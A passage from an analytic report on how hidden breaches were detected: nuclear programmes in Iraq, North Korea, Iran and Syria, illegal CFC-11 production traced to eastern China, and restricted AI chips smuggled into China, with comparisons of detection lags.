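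The second team arrived on 22 June. At Abu Ghraib and Falluja, Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out and moved equipment that the chief inspector had ordered them to leave in place. While some inspectors waited at the front gate of one military camp, others photographed a convoy leaving at the back. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. By 4 July the team had concluded that Iraq had been running an undeclared EMIS programme. Iraq admitted to a substantial enrichment programme three days later, and on 18 July the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement.

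Inspectors therefore found in 51 days what routine safeguards had missed for about nine years. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) has photographs of the huge magnet poles they recovered. The inspectors had intelligence, the right to go to suspect sites, and people with different skills, including Jay Davis, an accelerator expert who wrote an account with Kay (Davis and Kay, 1992). They had these advantages because Iraq had just lost a war, so their success is weak evidence of what a state would accept in peacetime.

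Even these inspectors missed a crash programme, begun after Iraq invaded Kuwait, to make a bomb from the highly enriched reactor fuel that inspectors were still checking. Iraq admitted this after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. The bombing stopped the programme. In early 1991 Iraq had a nearly complete design for a warhead about 120 cm across, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. The crash programme could therefore have produced a bomb much sooner than the calutrons, and inspections six months apart might have come too late.

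### How samples contradicted North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. By then it had a small reactor at Yongbyon, which had started up in 1986, and a plant, the Radiochemical Laboratory, for separating plutonium from used fuel. In May 1992 it gave the IAEA its first declaration. North Korean officials said they had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. They showed inspectors about 100 grams, which they said was all they had.

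Inspectors tested this account by measuring isotopes in the plutonium, in the liquid waste from separating it, and in traces they wiped from equipment. The method depends on how plutonium forms and decays.

In a reactor, uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. The longer the fuel stays in, the more of this plutonium captures further neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and then plutonium-241, so the proportions of these isotopes indicate how long a batch of fuel was in the reactor. When a plant separates the plutonium from that batch, a little ends up in the waste, with the same proportions as the main product. In the samples, the proportions in North Korea's waste did not match those in the plutonium it had shown, so the two could not have come from the same operation.

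The samples also contained a clock. Half of any amount of plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 every 14.3 years or so. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then begins to build up again from zero. If *R* is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation is roughly:

*t = (14.3 years / ln 2) × ln(1 + R)*

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, samples taken in 1992 should have had ratios of around 10%. Instead, the samples gave several different ages, which pointed to operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korean officials seem not to have known how precisely a laboratory could date specks of plutonium left on equipment.

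The inconsistencies emerged within months of the declaration. They implied that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had admitted, according to a history on a United Nations website. But a milligram and a kilogram from the same batch have the same isotope ratios, so the IAEA could not tell whether the hidden amount came to grams or kilograms, as Albright (1994) explains in *North Korean Plutonium Production*. Using intelligence as well as the inspections, he thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg. By the IAEA's measure, the upper end was more than enough for a bomb, while 100 grams was far too little.

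### Why the finding did not end the programme

Inspectors might have been able to work out the missing quantity from waste. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon where it suspected North Korea had hidden waste, and showed its board American satellite photographs of them. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. In March it announced it would leave the NPT, but it suspended the withdrawal shortly before it took effect.

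Inspectors could also use the reactor's fuel to check its history. Rods that had been there since 1986 should have absorbed many more neutrons than rods loaded in 1989 to replace a batch that North Korea had secretly removed. To tell the difference, inspectors had to sample rods whose positions in the reactor were known. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel too quickly and without preserving a record of those positions. The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, warned that his inspectors could not take samples properly and might soon lose the ability to verify what had happened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994).

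The United States considered sanctions and a military strike, then settled for a deal. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze plutonium production in return for fuel oil, economic cooperation and two power reactors. Alvarez (2020), who worked on the project, recalls that about 8,000 spent rods had to go into safe storage under IAEA surveillance. The agreement postponed the question of how much plutonium North Korea had already made.

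The freeze came about two years after the finding and lasted eight. It collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium enrichment programme. In January 2003 American satellites detected trucks moving fuel rods at Yongbyon. Wolfsthal (2003), in *Getting Back to Go*, thought the rods could be on their way to the plutonium plant. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

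North Korea had also kept its enrichment work well hidden. In November 2010 its officials showed visiting Americans a new centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. The Congressional Research Service (2013) mentions this visit and estimates that by then North Korea had 30 to 50 kg of separated plutonium. Inspectors have had no access since 2009. UN News (2025) reported that in June 2025 the IAEA, relying on remote monitoring, could say only that the old reactor was probably still running and that plutonium separation had probably resumed.

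### Wiping surfaces and widening access

The discoveries in Iraq and North Korea changed what the IAEA looked for. It started regular environmental sampling in the mid-1990s, within its existing powers. An inspector wipes a wall, bench or piece of equipment with a clean cotton cloth, and a laboratory then searches the dust for uranium and plutonium. Enrichment and reprocessing release tiny particles that are very hard to remove completely.

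A particle of uranium oxide one micrometre wide, about a hundredth the width of a human hair, weighs roughly six trillionths of a gram. It still contains about 13 billion uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to measure the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. If a plant has supposedly never enriched uranium beyond 5%, a particle enriched to 60% needs an explanation. A few particles do not show how much uranium someone enriched or where, and people can carry them from one place to another.

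The IAEA also began asking for plans of new facilities earlier. Under the old rule, Code 3.1, a state normally had to provide them no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could build almost an entire enrichment plant before having to declare it. A revised version, introduced in the 1990s, requires notice as soon as the state decides to build.

Wider access required a new agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also take environmental samples at other locations to resolve questions. Such a protocol would have let inspectors in Iraq in the 1980s ask to enter the buildings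 next to the reactors.

More than 140 states have the IAEA's Additional Protocol in force, but it is voluntary, and the agency still has to decide where to look. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, observe that detection has tended to improve in bursts after crises, as when the protocol followed the failure to detect Iraq's undeclared nuclear work.

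### Iran's centrifuges and the plant at Natanz

Iran accepted safeguards in 1974. In 1985 it began secret work on centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and it soon bought designs and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. At that time, states did not have to declare research that used no nuclear material. The clear breaches came later, when Iran imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it and tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran between 1999 and 2002.

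In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz. The group described it as a plant for making reactor fuel, but in December the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images and identified it as an enrichment plant. By most accounts, the US government already knew about the site and had told the IAEA. Some reports suggest that a foreign intelligence service gave the exiles their information, but nobody has confirmed this.

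Building the plant in secret was not itself a violation under the old Code 3.1, since no uranium had arrived, but its exposure led inspectors to the undeclared work behind it. In 2003 Iran delayed their visit to Kalaye and renovated the building, but samples from there contained particles of enriched uranium. That October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium.

Some of the particles were highly enriched, which suggested that Iran had come much closer to making bomb material than it admitted. Iran said the particles came from contaminated imported equipment. The IAEA later compared them with centrifuge parts from Pakistan and found that most of the evidence supported this explanation. Environmental sampling had correctly shown that Iran lied about whether it had used uranium, but it could also have led people to overestimate how far Iran had enriched it.

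### Fordow and the weapons archive

Iran's next enrichment plant was in tunnels under a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran has said it began the project in 2007, but Western officials and the IAEA thought construction was under way by 2006. American, British and French intelligence agencies had watched the site for several years, but until early 2009 the American government was not confident it was an enrichment plant. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, apparently because it had learned that others knew. Four days later the leaders of the three countries made it public.

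Iran argued that it had again given more than 180 days' notice. It had accepted the revised Code 3.1 in 2003 but said in 2007 that it was returning to the old version. The IAEA replied that a state could not make that change alone. Waiting let Western governments collect more evidence, but it also meant they knew about a suspect site for years while the inspectors did not.

Evidence of work on the bomb itself came out even more slowly. Iran had a coordinated programme to design and build nuclear warheads, the Amad Plan, from about 1999 until 2003. American intelligence obtained documents about it in 2004 and shared them with the IAEA the following year. The IAEA published a detailed account in November 2011. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages and computer files from an archive about the programme. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu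 announced the theft three months later, and Iran called the material fake.

Governments had therefore known the outline of the weapons work for 14 years before the archive came to light. The archive mainly provided names, photographs and locations. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) note in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the IAEA paused its inquiry into Iran's past between 2015 and 2018 and began a major new one in 2019. The agency asked about four undeclared locations, and samples from three of them contained uranium particles. One had been in use around 2003, so inspectors were finding traces of activity more than 15 years old.

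The IAEA's assessment of Iran, completed in May 2025, contained clear evidence of past violations but none of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. On 12 June, the day before Israel attacked Iran, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes this as the first such finding in nearly two decades.

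### Syria's reactor

Syria began building a reactor near the Euphrates in about 2001, with North Korean help, and disguised it inside a plain square building. American satellites had photographed the site, but analysts did not recognise it. By spring 2007 Israel had identified the reactor from photographs taken inside the building, and told the United States. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007, before it started operating. The US government released the evidence in April 2008, and IAEA inspectors visited that June. Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building, but the inspectors found uranium particles that Syria's explanations could not account for. The IAEA, whose inspectors had learned of the original building only after the bombing, concluded in 2011 that it had very probably been a reactor.

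### Whether the reforms shortened the lags

The dates below are mostly approximate.

| Activity | Start | Who knew before the public | Exposure | Lag to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's calutrons | About 1982 | United States, for a few weeks | July 1991 | 9 years |
| North Korea's false plutonium declaration | May 1992 | IAEA and United States, for some months | Early 1993 | Under 1 year |
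| Iran's centrifuge research | 1985 | Some Western agencies had suspicions in the 1990s | 2003 | 18 years |
| Natanz plant | 2000 or 2001 | United States and probably the IAEA | August 2002 | 1 to 2 years |
| Iran's Amad Plan | About 1999 | United States from 2004, IAEA from 2005 | November 2011 | 12 years |
| Fordow plant | 2006 or 2007 | United States, Britain and France | September 2009 | 2 to 3 years |
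| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | Israel and United States | April 2008 | 7 years |

Some of these lags change considerably when counted from a different starting point. Iran's centrifuge research was secret for 18 years, but only 12 years passed between its unreported uranium import in 1991 and exposure. North Korea had been separating plutonium since 1989, before its safeguards agreement took effect.

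The lags for Natanz and Fordow are shorter than Iraq's nine years, but they are measured from the construction of large plants, whereas Iraq's is measured from the start of research. Measured from the construction of Tarmiya in the late 1980s, Iraq's lag falls to a few years. This better comparison suggests a modest improvement at best. Syria's reactor went undetected for longer than either Iranian plant, even though it was a large building above ground and the reforms were well established.

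Intelligence agencies or exiles, not inspectors, first discovered Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian site. Environmental sampling later made suspicions easier to prove when a government denied what it had done or had cleaned up, but it did little to help inspectors work out which building in a country to suspect. Inspections of AI data centres would have the same limit.

These cases are a weak test of the Additional Protocol. North Korea and Syria did not have it in force. Iran applied it provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006, and most of the construction at Fordow seems to have happened after that. No state is known to have built a secret enrichment plant or reactor while fully applying the protocol. That may be because the protocol deters cheating, because states that want to cheat refuse it, or because one has done so without being detected. The record is not enough to tell these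 explanations apart.

### What inspectors can see in Iran now

Iran resumed provisionally applying the protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped again in February 2021, after the United States left the deal. It also stopped applying the revised Code 3.1 and ended IAEA access to the workshops that make centrifuges. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium, so they knew a lot about Iran's declared material but less and less about everything else. They lost most of what they still knew in the war of June 2025.

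Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began. Before the strikes Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The uranium-235 in it came to more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities, at 25 kg each:

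*440.9 kg × 0.60 / 25 kg ≈ 10.6*

Iran had enough for about ten bombs by that measure. The IAEA aims to check such material every month, but nobody outside Iran has verified any of this stock for nearly 18 months.

Inspectors returned for a while. Iran and the IAEA agreed new procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and by November inspectors had visited many of the facilities untouched by the war (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the IAEA's board adopted another resolution asking for information about the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped completely until June, when a team went to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

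Nuclear sites suffered less damage in 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* says there have been no major strikes on them since the first war. The IAEA's list for March includes damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities escaped damage in June 2025, but the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board in November 2026 that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Elsewhere the IAEA depends largely on commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it used them to spot vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying or whether the uranium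 was still there.

The IAEA does not know the "exact location" of an enrichment plant that Iran has declared at Isfahan, though diplomats think it is in the tunnels there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency about the new plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. In February 2026 Iran said that the plant had also been attacked. i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026) reports that Iran has withheld the design plans. Earlier notice under the revised Code 3.1 would have given inspectors a chance to see the site while Iran was building it.

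Undeclared work is harder still to assess. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place to rebuild centrifuge production. Satellites can record digging there but not its purpose. The IAEA also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, because it had already lost the ability to monitor the workshops that make them in 2021.

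Iran objects to inspections partly on practical grounds, arguing that the United States sits on the IAEA's board and could use what inspectors learn to choose new targets. It also cites an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. In late November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack while the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster, Press TV. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling and say no technical obstacle prevents a visit.

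Iran's fear has some basis, since the United States and Israel have already bombed sites where inspectors worked, but it also gives Iran a convenient reason to hide uranium. The IAEA asked in November for "incremental steps" towards restoring access, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports. Even with full access, inspectors would have to reconstruct what happened to the uranium during a gap of at least a year and a half from whatever records and material Iran chose to show them.

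## CFC-11 from eastern China, a breach measured in the air

CFC-11 is an industrial gas that destroys the ozone layer. Scientists discovered that it was being produced illegally without the site access that inspectors need to check Iran's enriched uranium. They noticed that the gas's concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected, and later traced much of the extra gas to eastern China.

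### What the Montreal Protocol bans

CFC-11 is one of the chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that manufacturers once used widely in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. As a blowing agent, it makes liquid polyurethane expand into foam and then stays trapped in the bubbles. Gas that escapes hardly breaks down near the ground and eventually reaches the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits it and frees chlorine that destroys ozone.

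The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its amendments required developed countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 1996 and developing countries, including China, by 2010. Each government reports its own production, and the reported total had been close to zero since 2006.

The ban covers production rather than emissions, because old foam and equipment keep leaking CFC-11 for decades. The CFC-11 still inside them, called the bank, amounted to about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008. Scientists expected emissions to continue but shrink as the bank emptied.

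### Working out emissions from the concentration

The amount of CFC-11 in the air depends on how much enters and how much sunlight destroys:

*yearly change = emissions − (amount in the air / lifetime)*

*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) puts CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime at 52 years, with a range of 43 to 67. With a lifetime of 52 years, the concentration would fall by about 2% a year if emissions stopped. Any slower decline means CFC-11 is still entering the air, and the amount can be calculated from the equation.

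The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measures CFC-11 at remote sites such as Hawaii and the South Pole. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration averaged about 247 parts per trillion and fell by 2.1 a year. One part per trillion throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes. With a lifetime of 57.5 years, yearly emissions in thousands of tonnes were:

*24 × (247 / 57.5 − 2.1) ≈ 53*

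From 2014 to 2018 the concentration averaged about 230 parts per trillion and fell by only 1.1 a year:

*24 × (230 / 57.5 − 1.1) ≈ 70*

NOAA scientists used a more detailed model that treats the two hemispheres and the stratosphere separately. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) estimated CFC-11 emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%.

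With a lifetime of 52 years, the simple calculation gives 64,000 and 80,000 tonnes for the two periods, but the difference between them barely changes. The uncertain lifetime therefore left the scientists much surer that emissions had risen than of their exact level.

### Excluding innocent explanations

Stephen Montzka's team presented the slowdown at a conference in 2016. Their abstract, *On the Uneven Decline of Atmospheric CFC-11*, called new emissions an "improbable" explanation because global production was essentially zero. In their slides, the team derived a 30% rise in emissions and asked how it was possible.

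The researchers were treating governments' declarations as evidence against their own measurements. This was reasonable at first, since countries had complied well in the past and the forecasts had already been wrong once. Scientists had expected the decline to accelerate after 2002 as the bank emptied, but its rate had stayed constant.

Weather could have slowed the decline in CFC-11 without any breach. Air that descends from the stratosphere contains less CFC-11 because sunlight has destroyed some of it. If less of this air comes down, the concentration near the ground falls more slowly even with constant emissions. Montzka and colleagues ran simulations with the actual winds of those years and found that changes in circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But without extra emissions, the simulated concentration still fell faster than the measured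 one.

Weather also did not explain the growing difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the hemispheres. Most CFC-11 enters the air in the north and takes about a year to mix into the south, so higher northern emissions widen the gap. The gap grew from 1.8 parts per trillion in 2012 to 2.9 in 2014–2017, and in the simulations it grew only when emissions rose.

If the extra emissions came from old foam leaking faster, perhaps because builders were demolishing more insulated buildings, the share of stored CFC-11 escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Factories can make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but probably only in small amounts. Natural sources are also implausible, because old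 air trapped in polar snow contains essentially no CFC-11.

Measurements from the observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii gave a clue to the location of the emissions. In autumn, pollution from Asia brings industrial gases there, such as the refrigerant HCFC-22. CFC-11 levels did not rise and fall with those of the other gases before 2013, but they did afterwards, which suggested that CFC-11 was now coming from Asia too.

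The team submitted its paper to *Nature* in November 2017, and the journal published it on 16 May 2018. The paper concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it and that emissions had increased in eastern Asia, but it did not name a country.

### Tracing the gas to two provinces

Mauna Loa is too far from Asia for its measurements to locate a source there precisely. "The further you get from the source, the more diffuse the signal becomes," Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Bristol, told Eos. He and his colleagues used two closer stations, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma in southern Japan. When the wind blows from an industrial area, the CFC-11 concentration at these stations spikes above the background level. The spikes at Gosan stayed about the same size from 2008 to 2012, then grew from 2013.

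The scientists used weather data to calculate where the air in each sample had been. Each measurement then gave them an equation:

*spike = (influence of area A × emissions from A) + (influence of area B × emissions from B) + …*

The weather model estimates how much emissions from each area influence each measurement, so the scientists had to solve only for the emissions. A single measurement cannot separate one area from another, but the wind keeps changing direction. With enough measurements, the scientists could find the map of emissions that best fitted all of them. The team describes this work in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

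Rigby and his colleagues reported in May 2019 that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from Shandong and Hebei, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2019), and made up at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Four models gave the same two provinces but could not identify places within them.

Another gas, carbon tetrachloride, provided evidence of new production. Manufacturers make CFC-11 from it, and some escapes in the process. Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,000 in 2014–2017, an increase that leaking foam would not have caused.

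The stations could not show where the rest of the CFC-11 came from. According to Meteorological Technology International, a later NOAA study attributed nearly all of the global rise to three regions of Asia. However, the study's regional estimates are quite uncertain.

### The factories

Investigators found factories using CFC-11 almost a year before Rigby's team published its map. After the *Nature* paper appeared, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, contacted 25 Chinese companies that made foam or its ingredients. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) concluded from talks with executives that this was common across the industry.

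EIA estimated from these conversations that China was emitting 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes a year, enough to explain most of the global increase. EIA was extrapolating from what a small number of companies said about themselves. But the admissions were against the companies' interests, and laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in foam from three firms.

The New York Times' *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China* reports from Xingfu, a town in Shandong with about 1,700 businesses making cooking and refrigeration equipment. Zhang Wenbo, who owned a refrigerator factory there, told the reporters that he had chosen CFC-11 because it was cheaper. During the interview, four officials came in and ordered his factory to close.

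Two environmental policies had made the banned gas more attractive. China was cutting supplies of the main legal blowing agent, HCFC-141b, because it also damages ozone, and its price had surged. Stricter rules on insulating buildings had also raised demand for foam.

Shandong officials had known about illegal production for years. One plant made 1,100 tonnes of CFC-11 in 11 months before it closed in 2012, according to a court verdict. By 2015, officials said they had shut 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical in two years. A provincial environment office described "quite vigorous illegal production" in 2016. The global network could not have detected the 2012 plant alone, because its estimates of yearly emissions were uncertain by 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes. It could detect the violation only after many such plants were operating.

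### China's response

Chinese authorities raided two hidden plants in July 2018, one behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning and the other in an idle factory in Henan. The raids yielded about 30 tonnes of CFC-11 and 178 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) describes both raids and a third in May 2019.

Inspectors also visited 1,172 companies between August and October 2018, but found CFC-11 at only ten. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* reports EIA's argument that this understated the problem because the producers were unregistered businesses. Declared businesses were again easier to check than undeclared ones. A Hebei factory had also told EIA that it received warnings of inspections and hid its materials.

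The government therefore also targeted the supply of carbon tetrachloride. Only 16 companies in China produced it as a by-product, which made them much easier to watch than thousands of foam makers. From June 2019 the environment ministry stationed supervisors at all 16 companies and required the companies to install meters. A group of chemical companies offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal activity.

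China acknowledged individual cases but disputed the total. In May 2019 a ministry spokesman said investigations had found no large-scale illegal use of CFC-11 in foam. Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, told Caixin that the market was too small for the amount Rigby's estimate implied. If a tenth of the gas escapes during manufacture, 7,000 tonnes of emissions would require 70,000 tonnes of CFC-11, more than China's production quota for HCFC-141b.

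That objection depends heavily on the assumed leakage. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, cite industry estimates that 17% to 50% of the gas escapes while manufacturers blow the foam, in addition to losses while making the gas. They suggest production was up to two to four times the extra emissions. For eastern China, that would mean production of 14,000 to 28,000 tonnes a year, still a large hidden industry but a much more plausible one.

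Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019, returning to about the level of 2008–2012. The autumn pattern at Mauna Loa disappeared in 2019, and stations in Korea and Japan recorded a fall in emissions from eastern China that accounted for about 60% of the global decline. The decline came before the pandemic closed factories in early 2020.

### Dating the breach

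| Stage | Date | Basis | Lag from 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2013 | Global emissions began to rise | – |
| Suspicion | 2016 | NOAA conference talk | About 3 years |
| Finding | November 2017 | NOAA scientists submitted their paper | 4 to 5 years |
| Exposure | May 2018 | *Nature* published it | About 5 years |
| Admission | 2018, partial | China reported illegal plants but disputed the scale | About 5 years |

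The lags are counted from when the violation became large enough to measure. Counting from November 2011, when the Shandong plant that closed in 2012 began production, would add more than a year to each lag. Government scientists reached the finding without identifying a violator, which is unusual. The atmospheric evidence against eastern China appeared only in May 2019, about six years after emissions began to rise.

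The first raids came eight months after the finding, but only two months after it was published. Emissions returned to their earlier level between one and two years after the finding.

Exposure may not fully explain the fall in CFC-11 emissions. In January 2018, four months before the *Nature* paper appeared, China announced tighter controls on carbon tetrachloride. Chipperfield and colleagues note that eastern China's emissions of this chemical fell from around 2017, and those of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11, from around 2016. Some producers may therefore have been cutting back before the paper was published. Montzka and colleagues attribute the fall in CFC-11 to enforcement after 2017 in China and elsewhere. This is likely, but the effect of enforcement is hard to separate from a decline already under way.

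Stopping in 2019 prevented most of the potential harm. The extra emissions will delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by an estimated six months to three years. An earlier study had projected a delay of about 20 years if global emissions stayed at their 2002–2016 average. But the illegal foam still in buildings and appliances will leak CFC-11 for decades.

### Why it ended quickly

Detection took about five years, so the case was quick mainly because of the response that followed. The violators were private companies, which the Chinese government could close without giving up a programme of its own. Soviet leaders, by contrast, would have had to stop their own whaling fleets and weapons laboratories. China could also admit that companies had broken the law without admitting that the state had violated the treaty. It had financial reasons to act too, since the protocol's members were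 reviewing the fund that helps developing countries comply.

The companies could hide their plants but not the gas. Some escaped during manufacture, and the only large lawful source was a bank that should have been shrinking. (A data centre cannot avoid using power and giving off heat either, but lawful ones do the same.)

Scientists had been measuring CFC-11 since the 1970s to understand the atmosphere, so they had decades of data from before the violation. An emergency programme started afterwards could not have supplied that data. The scientists collected the air outside China, so they did not need China's permission or a reason to suspect it. Two independent networks later recorded the same fall in emissions, which made it hard to dismiss the result as one laboratory's error.

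### Gaps in the network

Those networks were designed to measure the global average, so most of their stations are far from industry. Chipperfield and colleagues list 20 ground stations for the global networks, none of them in Africa, South America or South Asia. China had its own station and a network of seven sites sampled weekly, but the station's data were not in the public archives.

More stations near factories would probably have shortened the delay, since nearby spikes are easier to interpret than a small change in the global average. Some delay would have remained, because Gosan recorded larger spikes from 2013 but the analysis that traced them to eastern China appeared six years later.

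China planned to start building its own monitoring stations for ozone-depleting substances in 2021 and to begin measurements in 2022. In 2025, the protocol's members were still working on wider gaps in monitoring. Their efforts include work to refine cost estimates, a search for lasting funding and a pilot project funded by the European Union on Bhola Island in Bangladesh, according to a timeline from the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

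## Restricted AI chips in China, a present-day case of hidden computing power

American law, not a treaty, restricts China's access to advanced AI chips. China agreed to stop making CFC-11 but never agreed to the chip restrictions, so this case is poor evidence of how a treaty party would behave, though it is better evidence of how hidden computing power is discovered.

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2026 it began considering licences for Nvidia's H200, a Hopper-generation chip, but it still bars the newer Blackwell chips. Reselling restricted chips is legal in China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

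### Routes into China

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for a Washington research organisation, traced restricted Nvidia chips through three kinds of records, including Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. The government records showed that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of the chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers bundled the chips into multimillion-dollar contracts and used uncredentialed companies as suppliers. The trade data showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

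Kondi used corporate records to examine Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Ownership alone doesn't show that chips went there, but some of the imported chips are also unaccounted for. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 processors, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites accounted for about 86,000. Nuclear inspectors make the same kind of comparison to look for missing plutonium.

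Some Chinese buyers hardly hid their purchases. In 2024 C4ADS, the organisation behind Kondi's report, and the *New York Times* searched more than 100,000 public procurement documents and found 12 state-affiliated entities buying restricted chips. Costello (2026) examined over 3,800 military and government records for the data company WireScreen. Official military procurement channels had published the notices, many of which named the Nvidia products. The buyers weren't breaking any promise their own government had made. If China had signed a treaty against such purchases, these notices would probably have disappeared or become much vaguer.

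The records are also a poor guide to the volume of trade. The purchases and shipments that Kondi traced total about $15 million, while a single American prosecution concerns $2.5 billion. Kondi thinks the findings almost certainly understate the trade.

Another route starts at the chip factory. In October 2024, researchers found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made a key part of an AI processor sold by Huawei, which had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. A Chinese design firm, Sophgo, had ordered nearly three million of these parts as if they were its own product, according to an April 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

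### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

The $2.5 billion case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that the scheme began around October 2023 and that prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder, Wally Liaw, and two others in March 2026. According to the indictment, a front company bought far more servers than it could store or use, and brokers sent most of them on to China.

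Inspectors visited the buyer and were apparently fooled. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say these were dummies that did not work, and that the real ones had already gone to China. The US Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. The indictment describes a recording from the night before, in which a broker, Willy Sun, and others use a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered questions. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports these details. Inspectors would have exposed the fraud if they had switched the machines on, but they could not have done so by counting boxes and reading labels.

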